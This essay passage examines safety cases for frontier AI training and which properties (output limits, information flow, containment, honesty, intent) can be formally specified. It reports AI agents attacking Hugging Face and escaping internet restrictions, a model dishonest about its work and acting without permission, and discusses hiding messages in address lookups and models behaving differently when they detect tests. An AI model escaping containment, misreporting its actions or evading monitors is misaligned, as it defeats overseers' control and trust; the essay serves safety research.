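In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation. Two months later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

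OpenAI's guidelines cover only training, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. They recommend cleaning the training data, penalising models that exploit flaws in their tasks, attacking sandboxes (isolated computing environments) to find weaknesses, and keeping records that an agent cannot alter. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that several senior managers should review each safety case and that any one of them should be able to veto the training run. None of the measures in these two accounts depends on a formal proof.

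| Claim | Main evidence | Scope for proof |
|---|---|---|
| The model will not attempt unauthorised actions | Alignment tests, reviewed training data | Little, without a specification of the behaviour |
| It cannot reach the internet during training | Sandboxes, virtual machines, simulated attacks | Good, for the software and hardware around the model |
| Monitors will notice an attempt | Tests of monitors that read reasoning, actions and activations | Mainly the mechanism that pauses the run |
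| Investigators can trust the records | Write-once storage | Good |

In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI withheld its model GPT-6.1 Astra because it did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. The model was sometimes dishonest about what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. As with interpretability, though, a developer learns more from a failed test than from a passed one.

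Help Net Security reported that in August OpenAI aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern, and that staff were expected to pause the activity unless they established within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. On that schedule, an agent could keep working for up to an hour after the concern was detected, and it can do a lot in that time. The September guidelines recommend that a run pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. OpenAI's monitoring added an estimated 20 per cent to the computing cost of running the models it covered.

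OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) states that the company "cannot yet fully rely on alignment" during research and depends heavily on sandboxing and security. It says the Hugging Face incident showed why sandboxing alone is not enough, and describes several layers of protection that can make up for one another's failures. How much the layers help depends on whether they fail together. Multiplying their failure rates is valid only if the failures are independent, which is doubtful here because more capable models may be better at evading both containment and monitoring.

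OpenAI's leaders have since proposed that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to cross an agreed capability threshold. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the criteria for the first threshold would focus on how well people can monitor the model, and that OpenAI has found monitoring gets harder as capabilities grow. Companies would therefore have to show that people can follow what a model is doing before building a stronger one, but they would not have to describe the model mathematically.

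### Which safety questions have a specification

Limits on outputs are the easiest to specify. If a network controls a drug pump and the dose must never exceed 5 millilitres an hour, a line of ordinary code can cut any larger value to 5. The limit then holds for any network, so engineers can prove it without looking at the weights. The dose can still be wrong, because 5 millilitres an hour may be far too much for a particular patient.

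Information flow also has a standard definition. Let $x$ be what an outsider may know and $s$ a secret. A system $f$ keeps the secret if

$$f(x, s) = f(x, s') \quad \text{for all } x, s, s',$$

so that changing the secret never changes what the outsider sees. Strictly, even a login program violates this, because it has to answer differently when the password is right, so real specifications list permitted exceptions. Proving the property for a language model that has the secret in its prompt is far beyond current verifiers. Keeping the secret away from the model is much easier, and the proof then concerns only the software that controls access.

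Containment works the same way. In September 2026, one of OpenAI's agents got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. "No message leaves this cluster" is a clear specification, and verified software could enforce it if the proof covers every route out. For example, a proof about web traffic would not cover a service that looks up internet addresses, and an agent could hide a message in the address it asks for.

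We can only partly specify honesty. A program can check whether an agent ran the tests it claims to have run by comparing its report with a log, and some of GPT-6.1 Astra's dishonesty could be checked this way. For statements about the world, honesty means that the model says what it believes, so a specification needs a variable inside the network that stands for the belief. Causal abstraction can be used to test candidates for that variable. But as the earlier example with the directions $p$ and $q$ showed, a direction that plays no part in the network's normal operation can pass every swap, and a valid proof about such a direction would not establish anything about the model's honesty.

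Intent is harder still, because it concerns what a model would do in situations that have not arisen. Part of it resembles the definition of secrecy, in that the model should behave the same way whether or not it classifies its situation as a test. If the input contained a switch marked "test", we could flip it and compare the outputs. In a language model, the clues are spread through the text, so we would have to find where the model represents that classification and change it there. OpenAI's guidelines recommend tracking whether models detect tests and blocking a run above a set threshold. A model that passed the comparison could still misbehave in response to another trigger, such as a date or a password, that nobody had thought to vary.
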